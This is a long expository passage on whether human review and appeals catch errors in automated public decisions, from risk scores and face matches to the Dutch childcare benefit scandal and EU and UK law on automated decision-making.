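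The county later discovered that a fault had given the tool wrong information, mostly zeros where a family had a history, so screeners had seen some scores that were too low and others that were too high. This created an experiment that researchers could not ethically have set up with real children. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what the screeners had done.

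Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. The screeners had evidently noticed something that the score did not reflect. The investigators who visited the homes mostly agreed with them. Of the families they visited in that range, more than half of those whose scores were too low received services, compared with 15% of the others.

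Screeners were much less successful when the score was too high. When the tool labelled a family's investigation mandatory by mistake, they stopped it 43% of the time, close to the 40% in the worked model, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval. But they also overruled 34% of all mandatory labels, so most of their overrides had little to do with the fault.

This result is weaker for criminal justice than it first appears, because an arrest on a false match resembles a score that is too high, the error the screeners caught less well. They had good reason to be cautious, since a needless visit distresses a family but a missed case of abuse can kill a child. Police and prosecutors may reason the same way about releasing a suspect. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount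 recommendations that were mistakenly high and to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences, which is safer for defendants.

The screeners had two advantages that many reviewers lack. They could hear the caller's account and open the county's records, where the family's history was correct even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also done the job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who started after the tool was introduced would have done as well.

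### What judges do with risk scores

A *risk assessment tool* estimates a defendant's chance of missing court or being arrested again. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best known in the United States, uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It gives scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for new crimes, plus a warning flag for violence. Each area uses its own formula to turn the scores into a recommendation for the judge, such as release without payment or *cash bail*, a sum the defendant must pay to go free.

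Researchers can't easily tell whether such advice improves a judge's decisions, because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, addressed this problem by randomly choosing which cases the judge would see a recommendation for, so that researchers could compare the errors in two similar groups of cases. The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data on 1,891 cases from the same trial and found no detectable improvement in accuracy.

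The trial also shows that the rate of agreement can overstate how much a judge defers to the recommendation. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 75% of cases when the judge saw it and about 70% when the judge did not. Seeing it accounted for a difference of only 5.6 percentage points.

A larger trial in four Utah counties used the same tool. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on 9,855 cases in which judges made the first decision after an arrest from a file, without a hearing. The judges often ignored advice to release people. Without the tool's output, they set cash bail in 52.7% of all cases even though the tool would have recommended release. With it, the figure was 46.1%. Among only the defendants whom the tool would have released, that works out as

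52.7 ÷ (52.7 + 13.3) ≈ 80%

without the tool's output and about 72% with it. These are raw figures, and whether the change was an improvement depends on how heavily one weighs a needless bail payment against a crime.

Human reviewers are not reliably more lenient than the tools they review. In Dane County the judge was more lenient than the tool, but in Utah the judges were generally harsher than the tool.

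Virginia has used risk scores in sentencing since 2003 to identify offenders who could safely avoid prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often overrode the tool's recommendations and that its influence faded over time, according to a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. If judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves, one would expect the tool's influence to have grown. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on judges, with little sign of over-reliance.

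These studies involve different tasks from the face experiments, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that studies of automation bias mostly involve questions whose answers someone could in principle look up, such as what is wrong with an aircraft, while studies in which people distrust algorithms mostly involve predictions. A judge knows that nobody can be sure whether a defendant will come back to court, and has their own opinion. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people who saw an algorithm's prediction of reoffending changed their own prediction in only 7% of cases.

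A warrant hit or a face match looks like a fact, and an officer usually has no independent view of whether a warrant is still active. The trials with judges are therefore good evidence about risk scores, but only weak evidence that reviewers will catch errors that begin with a record or a match.

### Why overruling a score is not the same as correcting it

A reviewer who often overrides the machine is not simply confirming every decision, but frequent overrides do not show that the reviewer is catching errors. In the worked model, someone who overturned 40% of all decisions at random would catch 200 of the 500 errors, as many as the original reviewer, but would also overturn 3,800 correct decisions. An agency that counted only overrides, or only the errors caught, might still rate this person's work as good.

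The useful measure is how much more often reviewers overturn wrong decisions than right ones. A reviewer who tossed a coin would overturn both at the same rate. The screeners in Allegheny County did better than chance, but not by much when the score was too high. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues separated the cases where the tool recommended cash bail from those where it did not, and found that the judge's overrides were not necessarily correct.

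Some reviewers are probably good at catching the machine's errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 bail judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm. The better judges paid attention to relevant details that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances in the case reports. The worse ones also used their discretion to add information, but it wasn't relevant. They were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

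Overrides can also introduce bias. In Virginia, judges departed from the recommendations according to a defendant's age, job, marital status and race, and Black defendants tended to get longer sentences as a result. A rule that simply encourages people to overrule the software could therefore increase the unfairness that review was supposed to prevent.

### Who answers for the error

Many laws and policies require a person to oversee an algorithm without any check on whether people can do so. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that promising it anyway lets an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise justify, because the agency can answer any objection to the tool's errors by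 saying that a person will check. He writes that these policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026).

Green would instead require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using it. The public would also have a say beforehand. This seems right for a tool that can send people to jail. But the process would be slow, and an agency that found it too demanding might keep an older procedure that nobody had ever tested.

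In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human overseer with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that normally flew itself. Much of the public criticism fell on them.

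Britain's sub-postmasters closely fit her description. They were the people nearest to Horizon, they had no control over its code, and some went to prison because of its errors. But it is sometimes fair to blame the nearest person. If the allegations in the Kentucky case are true, Ryan Kilmer himself chose to leave facial recognition out of his sworn statement. A fair inquiry has to examine what the person could have seen and done, as well as who bought the system and set the workload.

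Defenders of these tools answer that humans alone also make mistakes. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* puts the average person's error rate at 10% to 30% when comparing unfamiliar faces, depending on the test, so removing the software would hardly remove the errors. Unaided judges are inconsistent too. A study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The researchers' simulations suggested that following their algorithm could have either cut misconduct by up to 24.7% or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people.

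That reply supports using an accurate tool, but it gives little reason to rely on a reviewer to make the tool safe, and some of the evidence behind it suggests that the reviewer may make things worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help where the humans had been better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI had been better. These results don't show that courts should remove the humans. In Allegheny County, people limited the damage when the tool went wrong in a way that its average accuracy could not have predicted. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that replacing the Dane County judge with either the risk tool or a language model would have produced worse decisions.

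### A gun alert that staff had already cancelled

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating crisps. Omnilert software, which searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged the way he was holding the bag. About 20 minutes later, armed police arrived, made him kneel and handcuffed him. They searched him and found no gun.

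The school system's safety staff caught the error. In a letter to families, the principal wrote that the staff had reviewed the alert, confirmed that there was no weapon and cancelled it. But the principal, who had also received the alert, did not immediately realise it had been cancelled. She reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Omnilert expressed regret but said its process had worked as intended.

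The company was right in a narrow sense, because its software raised a possible threat and people checked it. The fault was that the people who would act on the alert received it but not its cancellation. The same fault kept recalled warrants active in Alameda County.

If a pupil really has a gun, waiting for a review could cost lives, so there is a reasonable case for alerting the principal at once. Any cancellation then has to reach everyone who received the alert, in a way they cannot easily miss, and someone has to confirm that the police have it. The alternative is to hold the alert until the safety staff have looked at the picture, which would have prevented this incident.

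### What a reviewer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four requirements for effective oversight proposed by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own conduct (not exhausted, for example), and want to do the job properly. The evidence on records and matches suggests more specific conditions.

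Reviewers need the source evidence to catch the machine's errors. For a warrant, that is the judge's order, while for a face match it includes the original image, the other candidates and anything that places the suspect somewhere else. The screeners in Allegheny County could correct a bad score because they could open the records behind it. The judges in Utah had only the charges, any criminal history they chose to look up, and a sworn statement of a paragraph or two, almost always from the arresting officer.

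**Time** matters as well, and an agency can work out in advance whether it has allowed enough. Faas and colleagues asked university staff and other experts to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which is

1,200 ÷ 82 ≈ 15 seconds

per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the system's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks. A reviewer of criminal records could do something similar by spending most of the time on entries with no disposition, names without a matching date of birth, and cases with the heaviest consequences. No such method would have rescued the instruction to terminate 735 students' records, which came 15 minutes after the email it answered.

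Baltimore County's safety staff lacked full authority because they could cancel an alert but did not control the call to the police. Formal authority can also be hard to use, as when an employee must write a justification for each override but can approve a decision with one click. If approving and overturning take the same effort, the reviewer has less reason to prefer one over the other.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because even a label can change what people see. As a precaution, reviewers can record their own answer before they learn the machine's. Participants in Hua and colleagues' study did that and still abandoned correct answers, so the agency should keep the first answer and send any disagreement to someone else. A second approval adds little if it rests on the same unexamined comparison as the first. Alain Vizcay Osorio's arrest warrant and later indictment both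 rested on one such comparison.

An agency can test whether human review works by planting errors among the cases its reviewers check. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. A police force could mix in warrants it knows a court has recalled, or face matches it knows are wrong, and count how many the reviewers reject. It would also need to include cases it knows are correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

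Even a small test can be useful. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between about 30% and 50%, precise enough to show that most errors get through. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find when real errors are rare. People who see hundreds of correct decisions in a row tend to stop expecting a wrong one.

A test with planted errors shows only whether reviewers catch the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant. A set of recalled warrants, for example, would not have revealed that Odyssey was turning drug registrations into sex-offender registrations. The planted cases must also use invented people and stay out of the live database, where a false warrant could get somebody arrested.

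## Does a right of appeal put mistakes right?

When a reviewer misses a mistake, the person most likely to notice is the one who has to pay for it. A driver knows whether she was in Leeds on the day of the offence, and a father knows whether he paid the nursery. An appeal can bring that knowledge into the decision, but only if the person is able to use it. That takes at least seven things:

- notice of the decision, sent somewhere the person will see it
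- reasons specific enough to answer
- access to the record behind the decision
- enough time to find evidence (Dickson's story allowed five days)
- help that costs less than the penalty, since nobody sensible pays a lawyer £500 to fight a £100 fine
- a penalty that waits for the result, because someone who wins after losing a home has not won much
- a decision-maker who is free to depart from the rule, or from the computer's answer, when it gives the wrong result

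A system can do fairly well on each of these and still fail most people. If each condition holds for 80% of those wrongly penalised, and the failures are independent, the share who get all seven is

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21, or 21%.

In practice the failures probably cluster, because someone without a settled address is also less likely to have a lawyer. That would raise the 21%, but the same people would be shut out every time.

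### What software does to a hearing

The American law professor Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), examined what happens to appeals when software makes the decision. One of her main examples was Colorado's welfare system, which prompted staff to ask whether homeless people applying for food stamps were "beggars", although no federal or state policy called for the question. An applicant it rejected could not tell whether a clerk had entered a fact wrongly or a programmer had invented a rule. The agency could not easily tell either, because the system kept no *audit trail*, a log of the facts and rules behind each step.

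The official who hears the appeal may also assume that the computer is right. American law disqualifies a hearing officer who has a personal or financial connection to the case, but not one who trusts software too readily. Citron proposes training hearing officers to expect errors and requiring them to explain in writing how far they relied on the computer's output. She cites studies in which both measures reduced automation bias. Training alone may not be enough, though, because volunteers in the face-matching experiments abandoned correct answers even though they knew how often the system was wrong.

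Her most original argument concerns money. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing what the person stands to lose, how much the extra procedure would improve accuracy, and what it would cost. An expert who can take a program apart usually fails that test. Suppose that the expert costs $40,000 and has a one in four chance of finding a fault, and that the claimant stands to lose $4,000. The expected benefit to her is

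0.25 × $4,000 = $1,000,

so a court would refuse. But the same fault would affect everyone in her position, and the expert is worth paying for once there are

$40,000 ÷ $1,000 = 40

of them. A statewide benefits system could repeat a mistake that often in a morning. Citron contrasts this with *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), in which the Supreme Court declined to require full hearings for nine suspended pupils. Nine hearings would have been cheap, but schools would have had to hold one for every later suspension too. A corrected program needs no such repeated spending.

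The arithmetic works only if the agency actually corrects the program after losing, and the people it has already harmed benefit only if it goes back to them as well. A hearing about one person's benefits doesn't usually oblige it to do either. (Other scholars have since argued that people should have similar rights when private companies judge them from their data.)

### The Netherlands: €500 short, €9,000 to repay

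Citron was mainly concerned with errors hidden inside software, but the rule that drove thousands of Dutch families into debt was public, and the country's highest administrative court had approved it.

The Dutch government pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance, based on their income, and the parents cover the rest. Afterwards, the tax authority's benefits office checks whether they paid the whole bill. The law had no rule for parents who had paid most of it. The benefits office decided that parents who could not prove they had paid everything for a year were entitled to nothing for that year. This became known as the *all-or-nothing* reading.

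The Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019), the finance ministry order that replaced this rule, gives an example. A nursery charges €10,000 for the year. The parent receives €9,000 in benefit, or 90%, and should add €1,000, but pays the nursery only €9,500 in total. Under the new rule, the parent is entitled to 90% of what they paid:

0.90 × €9,500 = €8,550,

and repays €9,000 − €8,550 = €450. Under the all-or-nothing reading, the parent would have had to repay the full €9,000, which is 20 times as much. Either way, the parent still owes the nursery €500.

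Parents could challenge a decision at the benefits office, then in a district court, and finally before the administrative judges of the Raad van State, or Council of State. Those judges later investigated their own record. *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021) explains that the court accepted the all-or-nothing reading in 2011 and 2012, in cases where the parents could prove little or nothing. In one case, they could account for €1,600 out of €60,000.

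The court then applied the same reading to parents who had paid nearly everything. A ruling of January 2018 concerned a parent who could not account for €190 out of €17,061, or 1.1%, and had to repay thousands of euros. (The case became famous, and a working group at the court has since added some qualifications to it.)

There were serious arguments for the rule. The benefits office told the judges that checks were rare, so parents who risked repaying only the part they had failed to pay would have little reason to pay it. Parliament had voted down a hardship clause, and after several fraud scandals MPs were demanding tougher enforcement. The judges also wanted to treat everyone alike. But a deterrent doesn't need to be 18 times the shortfall, as it is in the ministry's example. And taking the whole benefit both from someone €190 short and from someone €58,400 short is an odd way to treat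 people equally.

### Why it took the court until 2019

By its own account, the higher court felt bound by its own earlier ruling that the law left no room to weigh the consequences, and so felt unable to weigh them in later cases. Judges at the district court in Rotterdam disagreed and were already making repayments proportionate. They wrote to the higher court, which discussed the letter in February 2014 but never answered it.

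The judges also had a misleading picture of what repayment involved. Lawyers for the benefits office told them that parents could pay in 24 affordable monthly instalments, and that the office would not collect the rest, unless the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. But the calculation of what a parent could afford ignored some of their other debts. Disputes about collection went to different judges, so those who approved the repayments seldom saw the consequences.

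From 2015, the court steered about 100 of the harshest cases into settlements. This helped those parents, but the Raad van State concedes that it probably also delayed a proper solution. Nobody recorded the settlements or told the district courts about them, so other parents kept losing under a rule that the senior judges were avoiding in the settled cases.

On 23 October 2019, the court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in two rulings. In the second, reprinted in Drahmann and Jongkind (2020), *AB 2020/86*, the court explained that the large number of cases had revealed how severe the financial consequences were. Parliament had not changed the law, so the judges could have read the same articles differently earlier, as they acknowledged when they apologised in 2021. The parliamentary inquiry into the scandal thought the judges should have set the statute aside if necessary. Most legal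 scholars who have written about the old reading consider it wrong, but a minority still defend it.

Many parents also lacked other things they needed for an appeal to work. In 2014, the benefits office stopped paying more than 230 families, most or all of them clients of one childminding agency in Eindhoven. In a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, MPs later complained that the parents got no explanation, and that years afterwards the office asked them to prove they had kept paying the full cost of childcare, on time, without the benefit. Many could not afford to pay it and had to give up work. According to Nextens, a tax publisher, the office also did not tell parents what proof it needed.

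In one of these cases, the office refused a whole year's benefit over a gap of €115. According to a parliamentary question published by the Tweede Kamer, the office promised at a hearing in October 2018 to look at the bank statements again, which a judge thought could take two weeks. It did so and still refused the benefit. The parents won in April 2019, about five years after the payments stopped.

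### The risk score, the inquiries and the money

Software helped to choose whose papers the office checked. From 2013, it used a *risk classification model*, which learned from past cases and scored benefit applications for the likelihood of a mistake. Staff then examined the ones with the highest scores. For a time, one of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory in 2020 and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. (The Eindhoven families came to the office's attention through a separate fraud investigation.)

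The model only selected people for a check, but the all-or-nothing reading made that check extremely expensive. If two parents were each €500 short, the one with the high score could lose €9,000 while the other heard nothing. An appeal would not have exposed this difference in treatment, because the judges looked at each parent's receipts, not at why the office had asked for them.

The parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and judges. The government resigned the following month. Each parent recognised as a victim receives at least €30,000, and some can claim more for their actual losses, but that process has been slow. By 2025, the government had recognised roughly 40,000 parents. Between 2008 and 2020, the Raad van State ruled on 1,591 appeals about childcare benefit. Even if each had come from a different one of those parents, it would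 have ruled on the cases of only about

1,591 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 4%

of them.

### England's Single Justice Procedure

The Dutch parents who appealed at least knew there was a decision to challenge. In England, hundreds of thousands of people a year seem to take no part in their own criminal case.

Under the Single Justice Procedure, which began in 2015, one magistrate decides a minor case such as speeding or littering from the papers, with a legal adviser but in private. New Law Journal's *Single Justice Procedure labelled secretive and unfair* gives a total of 780,383 cases in 2024, two-thirds of everything that magistrates' courts handled. With about 250 working days in a year, that is

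780,383 ÷ 250 ≈ 3,100 a day.

A case starts with a letter setting out the charge and the evidence. The defendant has 21 days to reply, and anyone who pleads not guilty gets an ordinary hearing. If the defendant doesn't reply, the magistrate decides the case based on what the prosecutor has sent. By most estimates, about seven in ten defendants never enter a plea, or roughly 550,000 people in 2024. The charity Transform Justice found that many are convicted without knowing they had been charged, though some presumably know they are guilty and ignore the letter.

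A human magistrate decides each of these cases and can acquit, so this is not an automated decision system. But the file looks the same whether the letter went to an old address or the defendant threw it away, and a magistrate with thousands of cases in the queue cannot tell which happened. Someone who learns of the conviction later, perhaps from a bailiff, can swear that they did not know about the case, which cancels the conviction and starts the case again. This remedy is generous, but it only helps people who know about it, and they normally have 21 days from learning of the conviction to use it.

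Even the law that limits the procedure escaped notice. The government admitted in a reply reproduced by Parallel Parliament that train companies had used it to prosecute passengers under the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, whose offences are not eligible. In August 2024, the chief magistrate declared the convictions in several test cases void, and the same reasoning applied to an estimated 74,000 in all. Magistrates had approved them one at a time. A literal-minded program with a list of permitted offences would have rejected the very first. (Many of the passengers had presumably travelled without a valid ticket, but the court had no power to convict them in this way.)

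Abolishing the procedure would also create problems. The Magistrates' Association's *Magistrates back reforms to the regulation of private prosecutors* points out that the procedure shortens backlogs and lets courts reach serious cases sooner, but also calls for more scrutiny and better protection for vulnerable defendants. A fairly cheap improvement would be to check the address before convicting a defendant who hasn't replied.

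Reform has been slow. In a consultation that closed on 8 May 2025, the Ministry of Justice proposed consistent standards for private prosecutors, such as train companies, and raised the question of how courts handle what defendants send in. The government expected to respond that year, but in June 2026 an MP was still asking for a date for the response (Sackman, 2026, *Private Prosecutions*).

### Why a success rate is not an error rate

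No government seems to publish how many people appeal automated penalties, or how many of them win. The Dutch court's figures are unusually detailed, but they don't include how many parents won. They cover 1,875 appeals over 13 years, 284 of which the parties withdrew.

Better figures would still be easy to misread. Imagine that an agency issues 10,000 penalties and 1,000 of them are wrong. One in five of the wrongly penalised people appeals, along with one in a hundred of the others, and the tribunal decides every case correctly. It hears

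(1,000 × 0.20) + (9,000 × 0.01) = 290 appeals

and allows 200 of them, or 69%. A newspaper might report that most of the penalties are wrong, when the true figure is 10%. The agency might reply that 97% of people accepted their penalty, which is true and equally unhelpful, because 800 of them should never have received one. All that the successful appeals establish is a minimum: at least 200 penalties were wrong.

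The success rate of appeals can also understate the agency's errors, because it measures how often the tribunal disagrees with the agency, and the tribunal can be wrong too. Before October 2019, if a Dutch parent who was €190 short lost an appeal, the statistics would have counted the decision against them as correct. Some of the Eindhoven families lost at the benefits office and in the district court, and won only at the Council of State. A count of district court results alone would have recorded their refusals as correct.

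An agency that wants to know its error rate has to look at people who didn't appeal. It could pick 400 penalties at random and investigate each one properly, using a rule it is confident is lawful. If 40 turned out to be wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 7% and 13%.

### Correcting everyone at once

An individual appeal corrects one case but may leave the fault that caused the mistake. In Australia, tribunal members set aside Robodebt debts years before the scheme ended, but Centrelink accepted those decisions and kept billing other people. In England, one driver's challenge to a speeding case on the M5 led police to drop more than 36,000 speeding cases, but only because National Highways looked for the cause of the error.

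A **class action** can include people who never complained, or never knew they had grounds to. But it needs lawyers who expect to be paid, and a settlement can end the case before anyone establishes what went wrong. The proposed North Carolina settlement will probably do that.

An audit can find faults that no victim could see. Few Queensland drivers would have noticed that a computer had unlawfully doubled their demerit points. But an audit does not return anyone's money, and an agency may keep the results to itself, as Baltimore did with an audit of its speed cameras.

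The best remedy for software errors is probably a **duty to reopen similar cases**. When an appeal or audit exposes a fault that is likely to have affected others, the agency would have to find those people and correct their cases without waiting for them to apply. It could often find them through the same database that spread the error. Michigan did much the same when it re-examined its computer's fraud findings and reversed most of them.

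The Dutch reform shows what happens without such a duty. The finance ministry's proportional rule applied from 23 October 2019, the day of the rulings. The court said that parents who had lost under the old reading should have a way to reopen their cases. But during its later investigation it left finished appeals closed and considered only the requests it received, so parents who had already lost three times had to start a fourth attempt themselves.

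Courts and agencies can fairly object that they need to treat old cases as finished, and that reopening thousands of them takes staff away from new ones. Cancelling all the old decisions without reviewing them would take less work, but it would also clear some guilty people, as the Post Office legislation probably did. That seems acceptable for a £100 fine, but it would not be for a conviction for violence, so somebody would have to read those files.

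Individual appeals would still matter, because they are often how an agency learns that it is punishing the wrong people. Citron observes that if a terrorist gets past the American no-fly list, officials may well study and repair the software, but they probably won't if the list flags a four-year-old. A successful appeal identifies an error of this second kind, and the agency can easily record its cause. The Raad van State's investigators recommended that judges start recording settlements and withdrawn appeals, and that they re-examine strict rules periodically. A count of the settlements would have shown that the judges were avoiding their own rule in about one in ten of the cases it governed.

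## What does the law require before a machine's output is acted on?

Appeals come late, and few of the people who need one get one, so lawmakers have also tried to make officials check a machine's output before acting on it. Many of these laws restrict only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, or arrests based solely on a face match, so they are easy to avoid.

Suppose an officer receives a face match, clicks "confirm" without opening the photographs, and sends a colleague to make the arrest. How much a law protects the suspect depends largely on whether it counts that click as a human decision even though nobody checked the match.

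### Europe's two rules on automated decisions

The European Union has two main data protection laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most organisations, such as banks and welfare offices. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers police, prosecutors and criminal courts, and each member state has to write it into national law.

Article 11 of the directive requires states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they harm a person's legal position or significantly affect that person. A state can authorise such decisions by law, but the law must include safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene.

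Article 22 of the GDPR is similar, but it also allows automated decisions that a contract requires or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Police cannot use either exception, which is sensible because a suspect's consent would mean little. Someone whom a bank automatically rejects under one of those exceptions has a right to give their side and contest the result, whereas Article 11 guarantees a suspect only human intervention. The directive mentions explanations and challenges only in its preamble.

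Neither article defines "solely". European regulators' guidance on the GDPR says that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, the officer's click would not count as human involvement. But the guidance doesn't bind a court, and the suspect would need some way to prove that the officer never opened the photographs.

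The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a poor score to an applicant who was refused a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

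Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that this depended on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use Article 22 against the agency, the only party that knew how it had calculated the score.

A police unit that runs face searches might say, like the credit agency in SCHUFA, that it only supplies information and doesn't make the decision. But if detectives arrested almost everyone the unit named, its output would count as the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA, even if a person confirmed each match afterwards. That case concerned the GDPR, and no ruling seems to have applied its reasoning to the police directive yet, though the two laws have similar wording.

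It would also be hard to prove. Few police forces publish how often they act on a match, and the Dane County trial showed that a high rate of agreement doesn't necessarily mean reliance.

### Five wrong hits out of six

The strictest European duty of human review covers the screening of air passengers. Airlines that fly into or out of the EU must send every passenger's booking details to a national *passenger information unit*. The unit's software compares these details with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and the CJEU (2022) upheld it only by interpreting the underlying directive as imposing strict conditions.

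The judgment confirms that in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people the software identified were wrong matches, according to the staff who reviewed them individually. The figure comes from a European Commission document and is based on the reviewers' verdicts, so it would miss any wrong match they let through and include any real suspect they cleared by mistake.

The court concluded that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on how well the manual check works, and set out what the check requires:

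- Staff must review every hit individually, and may pass it to the police only if it supports a reasonable suspicion.
- They need clear, objective criteria for the review, and must keep records of it.
- If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must follow the reviewer.
- The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court, and the court must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence.

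The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. Staff might be unable to find out why such a system had flagged someone, and would then have nothing to check. A reviewer who clicked through without looking at the file would clearly fail to meet these conditions.

The campaign group EDRi objects in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that an error rate of five in six should itself prove the analysis unsuitable. The court answered that the system had already identified some passengers who did present a risk. That is a fair answer if a wrong hit costs only a few minutes of an analyst's time and the passenger never hears about it. It is a poor one if the reviewers miss many of the errors. Of 600 hits, 500 would be wrong and 100 right. Reviewers who caught 40% of the errors, as in the earlier worked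 example, would send the police

500 × 0.6 = 300

wrong hits along with the 100 right ones, so three in four would still be wrong. To bring the share below half, they would have to catch more than 80%. This may be realistic for names, which staff can compare with dates of birth and passport numbers, but it would be much harder for faces.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

Most duties in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 apply to the system itself, so they do not depend on whether a decision is "solely" automated. A use on the Act's high-risk list generally remains high-risk even if a person approves each result. The list includes identifying people by their faces from a distance, estimating whether someone will offend, assessing the reliability of evidence, and helping judges to research and apply the law.

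Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. But an officer who can disregard a match may never do so. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

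The duty is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera. Nobody may act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The officer's click does not meet this requirement, because he acted alone and verified nothing. But the Act allows an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Police and border forces are probably the main users of the technology, so a country could exempt most of those the rule would otherwise cover.

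The word "separately" is also essential. In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) recounts how the FBI searched its fingerprint database after the 2004 Madrid train bombings and got 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The FBI declared a "100% positive identification" of Mayfield. The Spanish police disagreed and later matched the print to somebody else. Other FBI examiners had confirmed the identification, but they knew the first examiner's conclusion when they did so.

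Under Article 86, someone harmed by a decision made on the basis of a listed system's output has a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human signs off on the decision, because the decision need not rest solely on the output. But other laws can restrict the right, and a suspect who doesn't know that the police used software won't know to ask.

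Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses. The right to an explanation depends on the same list, so it probably has little practical effect until then. Under the Act's original text, public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply.

The Act also excludes ordinary software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Alameda County's court records system or Robodebt's averaging. The police directive, EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is more useful for a stale warrant. It requires authorities to take reasonable steps not to pass on outdated information, and to notify recipients if information sent to them was incorrect.

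### Britain reverses its default

Section 49 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, used to forbid police from making a significant decision solely by automated means unless a law required or authorised it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, police may now make such decisions if they provide safeguards. The ban still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone, unless the person explicitly consents or the law requires or authorises the decision.

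The *Commencement No. 6* regulations (2026) brought the change into force on 5 February 2026 for decisions taken from that date. In June the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, confirmed in *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) that all of the Act's data protection provisions now apply.

The safeguards require police to tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and let them obtain human intervention. Police can skip all of these if, for example, applying them would prejudice an investigation. Someone must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with no fixed deadline. The first meaningful check by a person can therefore come after an arrest, which is too late to count as human review by the definition used here.

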